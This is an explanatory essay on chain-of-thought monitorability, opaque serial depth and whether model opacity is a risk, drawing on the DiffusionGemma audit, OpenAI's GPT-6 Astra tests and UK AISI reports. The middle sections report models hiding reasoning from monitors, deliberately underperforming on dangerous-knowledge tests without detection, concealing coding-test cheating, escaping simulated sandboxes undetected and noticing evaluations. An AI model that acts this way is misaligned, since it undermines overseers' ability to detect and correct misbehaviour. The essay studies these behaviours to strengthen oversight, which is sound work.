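The two approaches agree on ordinary chains of thought and disagree on some important cases.

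| State | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought that training has made garbled | Probably unreadable | Readable |
| Draft text passed between revisions, with nothing else | Readable | Readable |
| Blend of several likely tokens | Readable | Unreadable |
| Activation fed back in place of a token | Depends on training | Unreadable |

The blends come from methods in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blends as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because the model never received such mixtures when it learned from human text. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, treating the blends as unreadable increases the opaque serial depth by a factor of about 1,000.

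The first row shows the main weakness of the Redwood rule. During later training, a model could learn to write gibberish in its chain of thought, and its depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness because a rule that depended on the finished model could not help a company decide what to train. They recommend using depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Depth is best understood as a measure of how much an architecture allows a model to compute without text, not of how informative the text will be.

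### The DiffusionGemma audit

The most detailed application so far is the audit of DiffusionGemma by Engels and colleagues. The model is based on Gemma 4 and revises its text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. Its commercial appeal is speed. According to Google's developer guide, *DiffusionGemma*, it generates tokens up to four times faster.

Between revisions, the model passes on the current tokens and a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. The vector is the kind of blend just described. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent and "dog" 40 percent, the vector is 0.6 times the list of numbers that represents "cat" plus 0.4 times the list for "dog". People can read the tokens but may not be able to read the vectors.

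Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound for each possibility, using a text of 256,000 tokens. For the unreadable case, they also used the maximum of 48 revisions.

| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Gemma 4 model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

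The two DiffusionGemma figures differ by exactly 47 × 12,435, so each extra revision adds 12,435 to the depth. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. If the states are unreadable, that would give a depth of about 160,000 to 210,000, which is 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4.

#### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contained anything beyond a few readable guesses by removing most of their content. In one version, they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another, only tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent. They spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens, which removed any information about which of those the model preferred. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science.

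They then examined the tokens that survived, using 800 prompts from real users. With the 3 percent cut-off, more than 85 percent of the tokens were related to the final text even after the first revision. Most were guesses at the word that eventually appeared in that position or nearby. Keeping the top eight worked less well because, late in the process, the model often gave one token most of the probability and the other seven looked like noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that those seven carried hidden information.

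The test used generous criteria, counting a token as "related" if it matched a final token up to ten positions away or was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those. Around a thousand different tokens could qualify at each position, and a common word such as "the" nearly always would. The stronger evidence is that the model needed so little of the vector. Even so, a list of readable words may have an unusual meaning in the model, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive.

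#### Monitorability

The audit also compared how well an observer could answer questions about the two models from their written reasoning and answers. Some questions were about whether a hint had influenced the model, and others were about which theorem it had used to solve a problem. The observer did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor.

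This result is less conclusive than it sounds. Engels and colleagues had to exclude six of the twelve available datasets, mostly because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in its prompt. In the only dataset designed to reveal deception about a task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect. The responses also spanned many canvases, and DiffusionGemma finishes each canvas before starting the next, so over a long response it behaves much like an ordinary model. Nobody has shown that reasoning within a single canvas is equally easy to monitor, and future models may have much larger canvases.

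#### Reasoning out of order

Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma departed from writing in order in several ways besides correcting an answer after filling in the reasoning. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted almost immediately that everything after about position 55 would be blank, before it had settled on the words. The final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, it often settled on the central logic before filling in the variables and comments above it.

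Sometimes the model predicted a word before it determined where the word would go. In a description of a function that checks brackets, "bracket" was a likely token across a group of neighbouring positions before it settled into its final places. The canvas could also briefly mix two versions of a sentence. When the model was counting the square numbers between 400 and 800, it gave roughly equal weight to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the choice between them shifted every later word by one position.

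These examples involved spacing, and the researchers found no convincing case that mixed two quite different lines of reasoning. But a monitor that saw such a mixture might struggle to work out which words belonged together. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues still judged the model's algorithm harder to understand than an ordinary language model's. The audit therefore reduced concerns about representational opacity more than concerns about computational opacity.

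#### The August follow-up

In August 2026, other researchers extended the experiments on the vectors. In the original audit, the model did worse when it could keep only one or two tokens per position. They traced most of this loss to the procedure for choosing tokens, which sometimes left the model repeating the same word until it ran out of space. The model performed well keeping only the most likely token at each position when they used a gentler procedure and 96 revisions instead of 48. Probes the researchers fitted to Gemma 4 also largely worked on DiffusionGemma, so switching to diffusion had not made existing tools useless.

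The follow-up also found exceptions, in which less likely tokens affected the result. The researchers asked the model to write a letter and then the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it normally chose G and J. While it worked, they raised the probability of H in the first position but kept G the most likely. One revision later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. Someone who saw only the most likely tokens could not have explained the K. When the researchers raised the probabilities of several letters at once, the matching second letters all responded more often than chance would predict. They found no significant effect of this kind for multiplication.

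The model also used a less likely alternative without any such interference. When asked for a sentence that reads the same backwards word by word, it started with one about falling leaves. Meanwhile, "All for one and one for all" gained probability, and the model eventually switched to it. The model did not switch if the researchers removed this alternative early enough.

In both cases, the extra information was still a set of ordinary words with probabilities, so a person could read it if the monitor recorded it. The follow-up supports the view that DiffusionGemma's vectors are mostly readable, but also shows that recording only the leading token can miss a cause of the output.

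Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque serial depth, because its vectors break their rule. They welcome research like this audit but expect it to work less well on larger models. The disagreement is mainly about how the depth figure will be used. The audit gives good reasons to use the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. A company planning a new diffusion model has no such evidence yet, and more training on difficult problems could lead the model to store less readable information in the same vectors.

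### Comparing depth figures

The published figures are upper bounds, so a low figure means a model can do little computation in sequence, but a high one doesn't show that it does a lot. The true depth could be much lower, because there may be a shallower circuit that no one has found. A ratio between two bounds is therefore only an estimate of the ratio between the true depths.

Depth figures from different papers are also in different units. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step. For example, multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero is one step for them and three for Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues also fit two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value and run some rescaling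 steps alongside other work. They suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a known model's, calculated in the same way.

Even with a single method, details of the code can distort a comparison. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token, and the program calculated a depth of 4,096. For Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its parameters for every token, it calculated 11,268. The researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower.

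However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48. The program also used a text of 512 tokens for one model and about 128,000 for the other, but this matters much less, since the formula's result for Gemma changes by only 128 over that range. Using experts lets a developer add parameters side by side instead of adding layers, which is a good reason to expect less depth for a given total size, though the developer still chooses the number of layers.

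Engels and colleagues' figures for Gemma 4 seem to show the opposite, but the figure for the mixture-of-experts model includes sorting that adds no real depth. That model, with 26 billion parameters, has an upper bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for a conventional model with 31 billion. Its code sorts the tokens so that each expert can process its share together, then restores the original order. The program counts this sorting as sequential computation, although it only makes the calculation more efficient. Neither comparison settles whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower.

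The sorting probably inflates the figures for DiffusionGemma as well, because it has the same underlying design. If the sorting added 10,000 to both models' figures, for instance, the true ratio in the readable case would be about 1.2 instead of 1.1, which would not change the conclusion much.

A different problem is that Sheffield and colleagues' definition of depth gives full weight to long paths that do very little computation. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers contains two rescaling procedures that repeat many times, and together these add about 12,200 to the model's depth. But each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly carry out any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw and suggest that a better definition might give such paths less weight.

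### Parallel computation and actual ability

A computation can be very large even if its opaque serial depth is low. If a network could score a million chess moves in parallel, it would need only 20 further rounds of pairwise comparison to find the best one. Its opaque serial depth would be only slightly greater than if it had considered ten moves. Low depth therefore rules out long chains of dependent steps, such as those in some kinds of planning, but not a very wide search or the recall of many facts.

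The same gap appears when several agents exchange activations. Together they may be no deeper than a single agent with latent reasoning, but they can do far more unreadable computation in total. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that one or more models can perform without communicating through readable text. In a September 2026 proposal, Redwood Research called opaque serial depth an incomplete proxy for such unreadable communication. It asked companies to disclose whether their agents exchange activations or use them to store shared memories, and suggested measuring how well models perform without a chain of thought.

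Measuring performance directly could also reveal when a depth figure is misleading. Some reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But in an informal test of how many simple operations a model can chain together without writing out its work, Astra managed about three times as many as any other OpenAI model tested. Astra may make better use of a similar number of layers, or the quoted depth may leave out a path between tokens. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the architecture for outsiders to tell.

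## Whether readable reasoning shows what the model computed

A model with low opaque serial depth can't compute for long without writing something down, but what it writes may still describe the computation inaccurately. Suppose a patient asks a model whether a treatment is suitable and mentions strongly favouring it. The model may recommend the treatment because of that remark, then give three medical reasons that don't mention it. The reasons are easy to read and might be sound, but anyone who relied on them would be wrong about why the model recommended the treatment.

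Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes the process that led to the answer. Monitorability is often an easier standard to meet, because it only requires that an observer can answer questions about the model's behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) extends monitorability to everything an observer can examine, including a system's actions. If a coding agent writes that it will cheat to pass a test, an observer can stop it, even if the agent's account of how it found the trick is wrong.

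### Text the computation needs and text it doesn't

To compute a distant row of Rule 30, a cellular automaton with no known shortcut, a language model has to work through the rows in order. If there are more rows than it can handle in one pass through its layers, it has to write some down and read them back. The written rows are then part of the computation, so if a researcher changes one cell in an early row, every later row will come out different, as long as the model keeps applying the rule.

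OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of text that the computation didn't need. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to think about the question in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. It must have retrieved the name in its activations, and changing the mug to a glass would presumably not have changed the answer.

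A model can also write text after the decision, as a justification. A justification can look exactly like the reasoning that led to a decision, so researchers edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the text probably had little effect on the answer, although the answer can also stay the same because the model corrected an inserted error.

### The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into text

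*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the main argument for relying on chains of thought despite these problems. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. The first is a propensity to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to, which training could change. The second is necessity, because the model can't do a sufficiently hard task without writing its reasoning down. The argument from necessity needs four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

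| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The most severe harms require long reasoning | Whether models can do harmful tasks with little or no text |
| Long reasoning has to pass through text | How hard a problem models can solve without writing |
| People can understand the text | Ratings of clarity, and tests for hidden reasoning |
| The text includes the part that would reveal the harm | How often monitors catch known misbehaviour |

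The case for the first premise is that a model would have to plan ahead to do something like copy its own weights to another computer without anyone noticing. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks are likely to require such planning, but they leave the question open. Some harmful actions might need little planning. For example, an agent with access to a company's database could delete it with one short command.

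An ordinary transformer has limited opaque serial depth, so long reasoning has to pass through text. People can usually understand that text because the model first learned to use words by imitating human writing. Korbak and colleagues call these two premises together the "externalized reasoning property". We can't tell from the depth limit alone how much reasoning a model can do within it.

They explicitly decline to assert the last premise. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. The necessity argument therefore supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. It implies only that some of the reasoning behind a difficult act will be in the text, where an observer has a chance of noticing it.

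### How much models can do without writing

AISI measures the limit with mathematics competition problems that the model must answer immediately. It estimates how long each problem would take a strong competition student, then finds the solving time at which the model gets half the problems right. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI's estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI's December report put Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about 6, according to 凤凰网's news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

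AISI warns that the first estimate for Astra may be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. But a separate test on a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

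These results are consistent with the claim that long reasoning has to pass through text, but they reduce the number of tasks to which it applies. A model probably still needs written reasoning to devise a sabotage plan that would take an expert several days, but it may not need it for one that would take twenty minutes. However, a figure for competition mathematics is only a rough guide to planning.

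### Whether hard reasoning can be hidden in ordinary text

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could do hard reasoning in secret while appearing to write about something else. It gave Astra a software task and asked it to also solve a mathematics problem and hide the answer in its code. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each of these problems. It could solve them during the software task, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the mathematics every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some of the problems, although it could usually solve them when it didn't have to hide anything.

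This is the best recent evidence for the necessity argument, since the reasoning appeared in the text and was recognisable even though the model was trying to conceal it. But the test favoured the monitor, which was told to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor in real use may not be told what to look for. Mathematics is also easy to notice in a software task, whereas a plan to weaken a company's security might look like ordinary security work.

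Models' written reasoning is becoming somewhat less clear. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader with the right context.

### OpenAI's results for Astra

OpenAI's main test of monitorability uses a second model, the monitor, to answer questions about what the tested model did. Some questions are about hints and methods, as in the DiffusionGemma audit, and others are about whether the output has some property, such as exploiting a flaw in a coding test. The researchers know the correct answers and vary whether the monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions or both.

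The monitor's score is g-mean², the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80 percent of real cases and leaves 90 percent of innocent ones unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Monitors that could read Astra's chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only its actions. But for most lengths of text, they did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote little or nothing. With longer chains of thought, the gap narrowed in several tests but remained in others. In one test where it remained, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's medical answers, but Astra gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. In such a case, the text is clear but doesn't reflect what influenced the answer, and making it longer doesn't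 fix this.

OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also do so to avoid detection. Control is harder to maintain in longer texts. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, Astra followed such an instruction in 60.9 percent of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

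Other tests checked whether Astra hides its reasoning without being told to when it knows about a monitor. In one, OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt mentioned the monitor but didn't ask Astra to avoid it, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

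Monitoring a model's actions is less useful when the model does badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed the models to fail some questions in a test of dangerous knowledge. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor of the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate failures and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. Companies use tests like this to decide whether a model is safe to release, and giving a deliberately wrong answer takes very little reasoning. This is a problem for the premise that severe harms require long reasoning.

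Nearly all the worst results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave, so they show what Astra can conceal but reveal much less about how often it would do so. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

### The UK report of December 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes similar trends across several companies' models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

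AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their chain of thought. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

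Models may also behave differently because they suspect someone is watching. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs in one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. However, OpenAI found that its agents' reasoning remained transparent when they tried to tamper with records of their own activity. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

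### Why the text drifts from the computation

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains these mixed results by treating the chain of thought as another internal representation, one made of words. Training shapes it to help the model produce answers that earn a high reward. A monitor uses the text for a different purpose, and nothing in ordinary training preserves details that are useful only for monitoring.

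Developers often train models to reason in fewer words because generating words costs money. Anwar and colleagues did this to an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Another model rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for clarity and for coverage (whether they included all the reasoning needed to reach the answer), two measures proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). After the training, the combined score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

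They then trained the model to make its chains of thought more informative about its answers. For each question, the model produces several chains, each with an answer. The reward for each pair is:

reward = [log P(answer | question, its own chain) − log(average of P(answer | question, chain) over all the chains)] ÷ length of the answer

If an answer is equally likely after every chain, the text makes no difference and the reward is zero. If there are four chains and the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and almost 0 after the other three, its average probability is about 0.2. The answer is about four times as likely after its own chain as on average, so the reward is positive. A penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain, because the model could otherwise give ordinary words a private meaning.

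This training recovered 56 percent of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating before the new training and 37.4 percent afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Simply rewarding longer text raised the share caught to 3.9 percent.

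The reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a chain that stated the answer in its first line would predict the answer very well without showing how the model reached it. However, Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness also improved.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when they are better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and training on text written by other models can both increase the controllability of chains of thought. Since companies do all of this to make models more capable, OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor.

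### Should models reason in activations instead?

Astra's release also revived the debate about latent reasoning. TNW (2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said it was extremely concerning that Astra could solve hard problems "entirely in its head". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from causing "a race into unmonitorability".

Critics of latent reasoning argue that it removes the one intermediate state that people can read without special tools. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model that reasons this way might not need to put any of its thoughts into words, so the necessity argument would no longer apply. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers should either keep chains of thought monitorable or train another model to translate the reasoning into text.

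Translating activations into text could be difficult, because an activation has room for far more information than a token. Meta tested its latent reasoning method, COCONUT, on the small language model GPT-2. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 16 bits. The activation that replaces a token has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Much of this space may go unused, but a short sentence still might not capture the content.

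Defenders reply that readable text already misleads people and will probably mislead them more as training continues. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless. The same weights produce the chain of thought, so this training can also make the reasoning look helpful and harmless, as Korbak and colleagues also warn. Activations aren't trained to look good to a reader. Defenders also think a vector that holds a complete thought might be easier to decode than a thought spread over many tokens that all influence one another.

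COCONUT provides some support for this. Its training begins with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with activations. When the researchers made the model switch back to text partway through a logic puzzle, they could see the probability it assigned to each possible next step. The activations seemed to represent several options at once, which a single line of text would not have shown. But the model was very small and the puzzles were artificial, and training on written steps may have kept its activations unusually close to language.

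The critics' best answer is that researchers can apply the same decoding tools to the activations of a model with a chain of thought, and can also read its text. A disagreement between the two would be a useful warning. Switching to latent reasoning removes one source of evidence and doesn't obviously add another. The error rate of the decoding tools is also unknown.

Defenders of latent reasoning can best respond that tools for decoding activations may work better on models that reason this way than on models that reason in text. If they worked much better, losing the text could be worth it. This is possible, and the audit of DiffusionGemma shows that states between revisions can be mostly readable even when they aren't ordinary text. But the burden of proof should be on the defenders, because text is available now and the advantage they claim is mostly hypothetical. A fair test would train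 two models of equal ability, one that reasons in text and one that reasons latently, and compare how much known misbehaviour observers could detect in each.

### What a reader can infer

A chain of thought is usually better evidence of misbehaviour than of good behaviour. Suppose one in five of a coding model's solutions involves cheating, and a monitor reading its chains of thought has the true and false positive rates that Anwar and colleagues measured after their training. A flag raises the probability of cheating from 20 to about 71 percent, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 14 percent. With the rates from before the training, about 20 percent of unflagged solutions would still involve cheating, so a clean chain of thought would be almost no evidence that the model hadn't cheated.

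A reader can infer more from an innocent chain of thought if the misbehaviour would have required long reasoning. How much more depends on evidence about the particular model, including how much it can do without writing its reasoning down and whether it can hide hard reasoning when it tries. For Astra, the available tests suggest that an innocent chain of thought is some evidence against a long and complicated scheme, but very little against a simple one.

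A reader can't tell from a model's written reasoning alone whether the stated reasons caused the decision or whether unmentioned factors influenced it. A bank customer who reads that a model refused a loan because of a missed payment would need other evidence to check that explanation, such as the model's decision on the same application without the missed payment.

Many users see only a summary of the chain of thought, and the separate process that writes it can introduce omissions of its own. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

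## Whether opacity is a risk in itself

A model can be unreadable, impossible to follow and misleading about its own reasoning without ever hurting anyone. To get from opacity to danger, an argument needs four claims:

- Inspecting the system cannot reveal a fault.
- Testing the system misses some faults.
- A missed fault can do harm.
- Nobody stops the harm in time.

A fault here is anything in the system that its users would reject if they knew about it, such as a pattern it learned by mistake or a tendency to deceive them. Only the claim about inspection is directly about opacity. For instance, Stockfish's programmers cannot explain the scores its neural network gives to chess positions, but they can measure the program's strength by having it play, and if they missed a fault, somebody would lose a game of chess.

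### Amodei's statement of the worry

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces many of the risks of generative AI to opacity. He argues that developers who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour they didn't intend, and struggle to rule it out.

This supports the claim about inspection, but the argument also needs the other three. Amodei gives two reasons to expect testing to miss faults. People can question a model to look for deception, but a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. People also find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) only by trying them, and there are far too many possible prompts to try. For the claims about harm and about stopping it, he relies mostly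 on a forecast that AI systems will become central to the economy and national security and will act with great autonomy. He thought in 2025 that no unexpected behaviour had yet become a major concern, but added that opacity also makes evidence of danger harder to find.

The argument that opacity is a risk in itself is much stronger for a general-purpose agent than for a narrow predictor. Training does not reward a network that classifies photographs of moles for behaving differently when tested, so a varied set of test photographs is much better evidence about that network than a conversation is about a model that might be deceptive.

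The two kinds of opacity bear on the four claims in different ways.

| Claim | Relevant kind of opacity |
|---|---|
| Inspection cannot reveal a fault | Both: people may not know what the states mean, or how the states lead to the output |
| Testing misses some faults | Both, indirectly: reading the states can suggest what to test, and following the computation can show what would happen on untested inputs |
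| A missed fault can do harm | Neither: this depends on what people do with the output |
| Nobody stops the harm in time | Mainly representational, if a readable state would have given a warning; computational, if there is no time to follow the steps |

Computational opacity alone only partly prevents inspection. A chess player can still examine any position in a chess engine's search, and the proof assistant Lean can check every line of a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

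### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London objects that people have long relied on things they couldn't explain, and that medicine is full of examples. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had good evidence that the drug helped.

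A convincing explanation can even cause harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Researchers in another trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group. London adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, it may be unclear what information they are using or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.

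London concludes that regulators should limit each AI system to the tasks for which careful studies have shown it to be accurate. London also recommends that hospitals compare a system with standard care before adopting it and keep auditing it afterwards. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI policy in general, with validation before and after release, outside audits and liability incentives. Neither proposal makes AI systems easier to interpret, but both try to weaken the claim that testing misses faults.

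The analogy with medicines is limited because a drug trial tests the same molecule that patients will later take, whereas developers keep changing AI systems. Wood and Rebera point out that a system retrained every few weeks or months may be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it.

It can also be hard to know which use to test. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. The prediction was accurate because hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. London argues that the network predicted who would die given the usual care, while doctors wanted to know who most needed care, and that hospitals should use it only for the first purpose.

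This is right, but a hospital would still need a way to notice the difference. Testing the network on past records would have confirmed its predictions, since the records contain the same pattern. A trial in which doctors used the scores to decide whom to admit would probably have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients with asthma in danger. A doctor who could read the model would have seen that asthma lowered the score, and could have objected before any trial began. Readability helps people work out what to validate here, though it doesn't replace validation.

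### Krishnan on means and ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further than London and questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her argument that words such as "interpretable" have no clear meaning when people apply them to algorithms. It is often unclear whether people want to understand the prediction, the process that led to it or the reasons that would justify it. An explanation can provide one of these without the others. For example, a true account of which neurons fired doesn't justify an answer.

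Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, a bank can look for discrimination without reading the model's internal states by comparing refusal rates between groups, or by rerunning an application with one detail changed to see whether the decision changes.

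Krishnan's point about means and ends fits the four claims, since reading a system reduces danger only if it helps someone find or stop a fault. But whether the alternatives are good enough depends on the fault. They often work for detecting discrimination because the bank knows which characteristics to vary. If Amodei is right that outside tests are unreliable for deception, reading the model's states may be one of the few ways left to detect it. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

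### Rudin's case for readable models

A third position is that people often don't need an opaque model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start. She rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, especially for data whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or income.

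Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much simpler model, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these applies:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

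On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and a simple model with three rules had similar error rates. The simple model needs fewer answers, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of answers, and their mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three rules also leave it out, but anyone who read them would see that.

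COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks because it is opaque mainly through secrecy. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. In her more relevant medical example, researchers found that a neural network was relying on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which describes the machine rather than the patient's body. Such a network might do well on more images from the same hospitals and badly elsewhere, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote gives two reasons to worry about opacity in medical models. They may not carry over to new settings, as in this example, and doctors may make worse decisions with them.

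Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also considers a weaker rule, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. London would have little reason to oppose either, since he objects to giving up accuracy and neither rule requires that. He and Rudin disagree mainly about how often people have to choose between accuracy and readability.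 Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

### Hurricane forecasting as a test

Google DeepMind's hurricane model now looks like such an application. Conventional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere using quantities a meteorologist can read, such as wind speed and pressure, although nobody could follow all the calculations. DeepMind's model learns from historical records instead. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

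The model is nevertheless more accurate than the readable alternatives. In 2025 it beat even the Center's official track forecasts over nearly every forecast period (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). It was ahead again by September 2026, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

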